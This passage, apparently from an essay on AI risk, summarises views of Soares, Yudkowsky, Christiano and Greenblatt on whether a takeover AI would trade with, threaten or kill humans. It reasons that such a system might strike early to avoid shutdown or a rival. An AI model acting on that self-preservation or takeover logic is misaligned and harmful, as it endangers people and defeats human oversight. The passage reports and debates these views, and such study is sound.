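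Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive lead. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that even superintelligences that had agreed to share the universe would not want humans to create another one that demanded a share. This would be a reason to stop people from building AI, though not necessarily to kill them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that a dominant AI society could run several superintelligent guards for every person, since the guards would use little energy compared with what is needed to keep that person alive.

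A system that was powerful but not dominant might need people to run its power stations and repair its machines, and people could fight back. The cost c would then be high, so trade might suit the system better than war, at least until it had its own factories and robots. But weakness can make violence more useful. Christiano notes that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no other way to be sure of winning. Greenblatt also expects a larger share of people to die in a takeover by less powerful AIs, although he thinks a system might spare people to keep its human allies.

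How long such a system would cooperate with people depends partly on what it expects them to do. If it is growing stronger and expects no threat from them, it can keep cooperating until it no longer needs them. If it expects them to shut it down or build a rival soon, it may act against them early, even with a poor chance of success.
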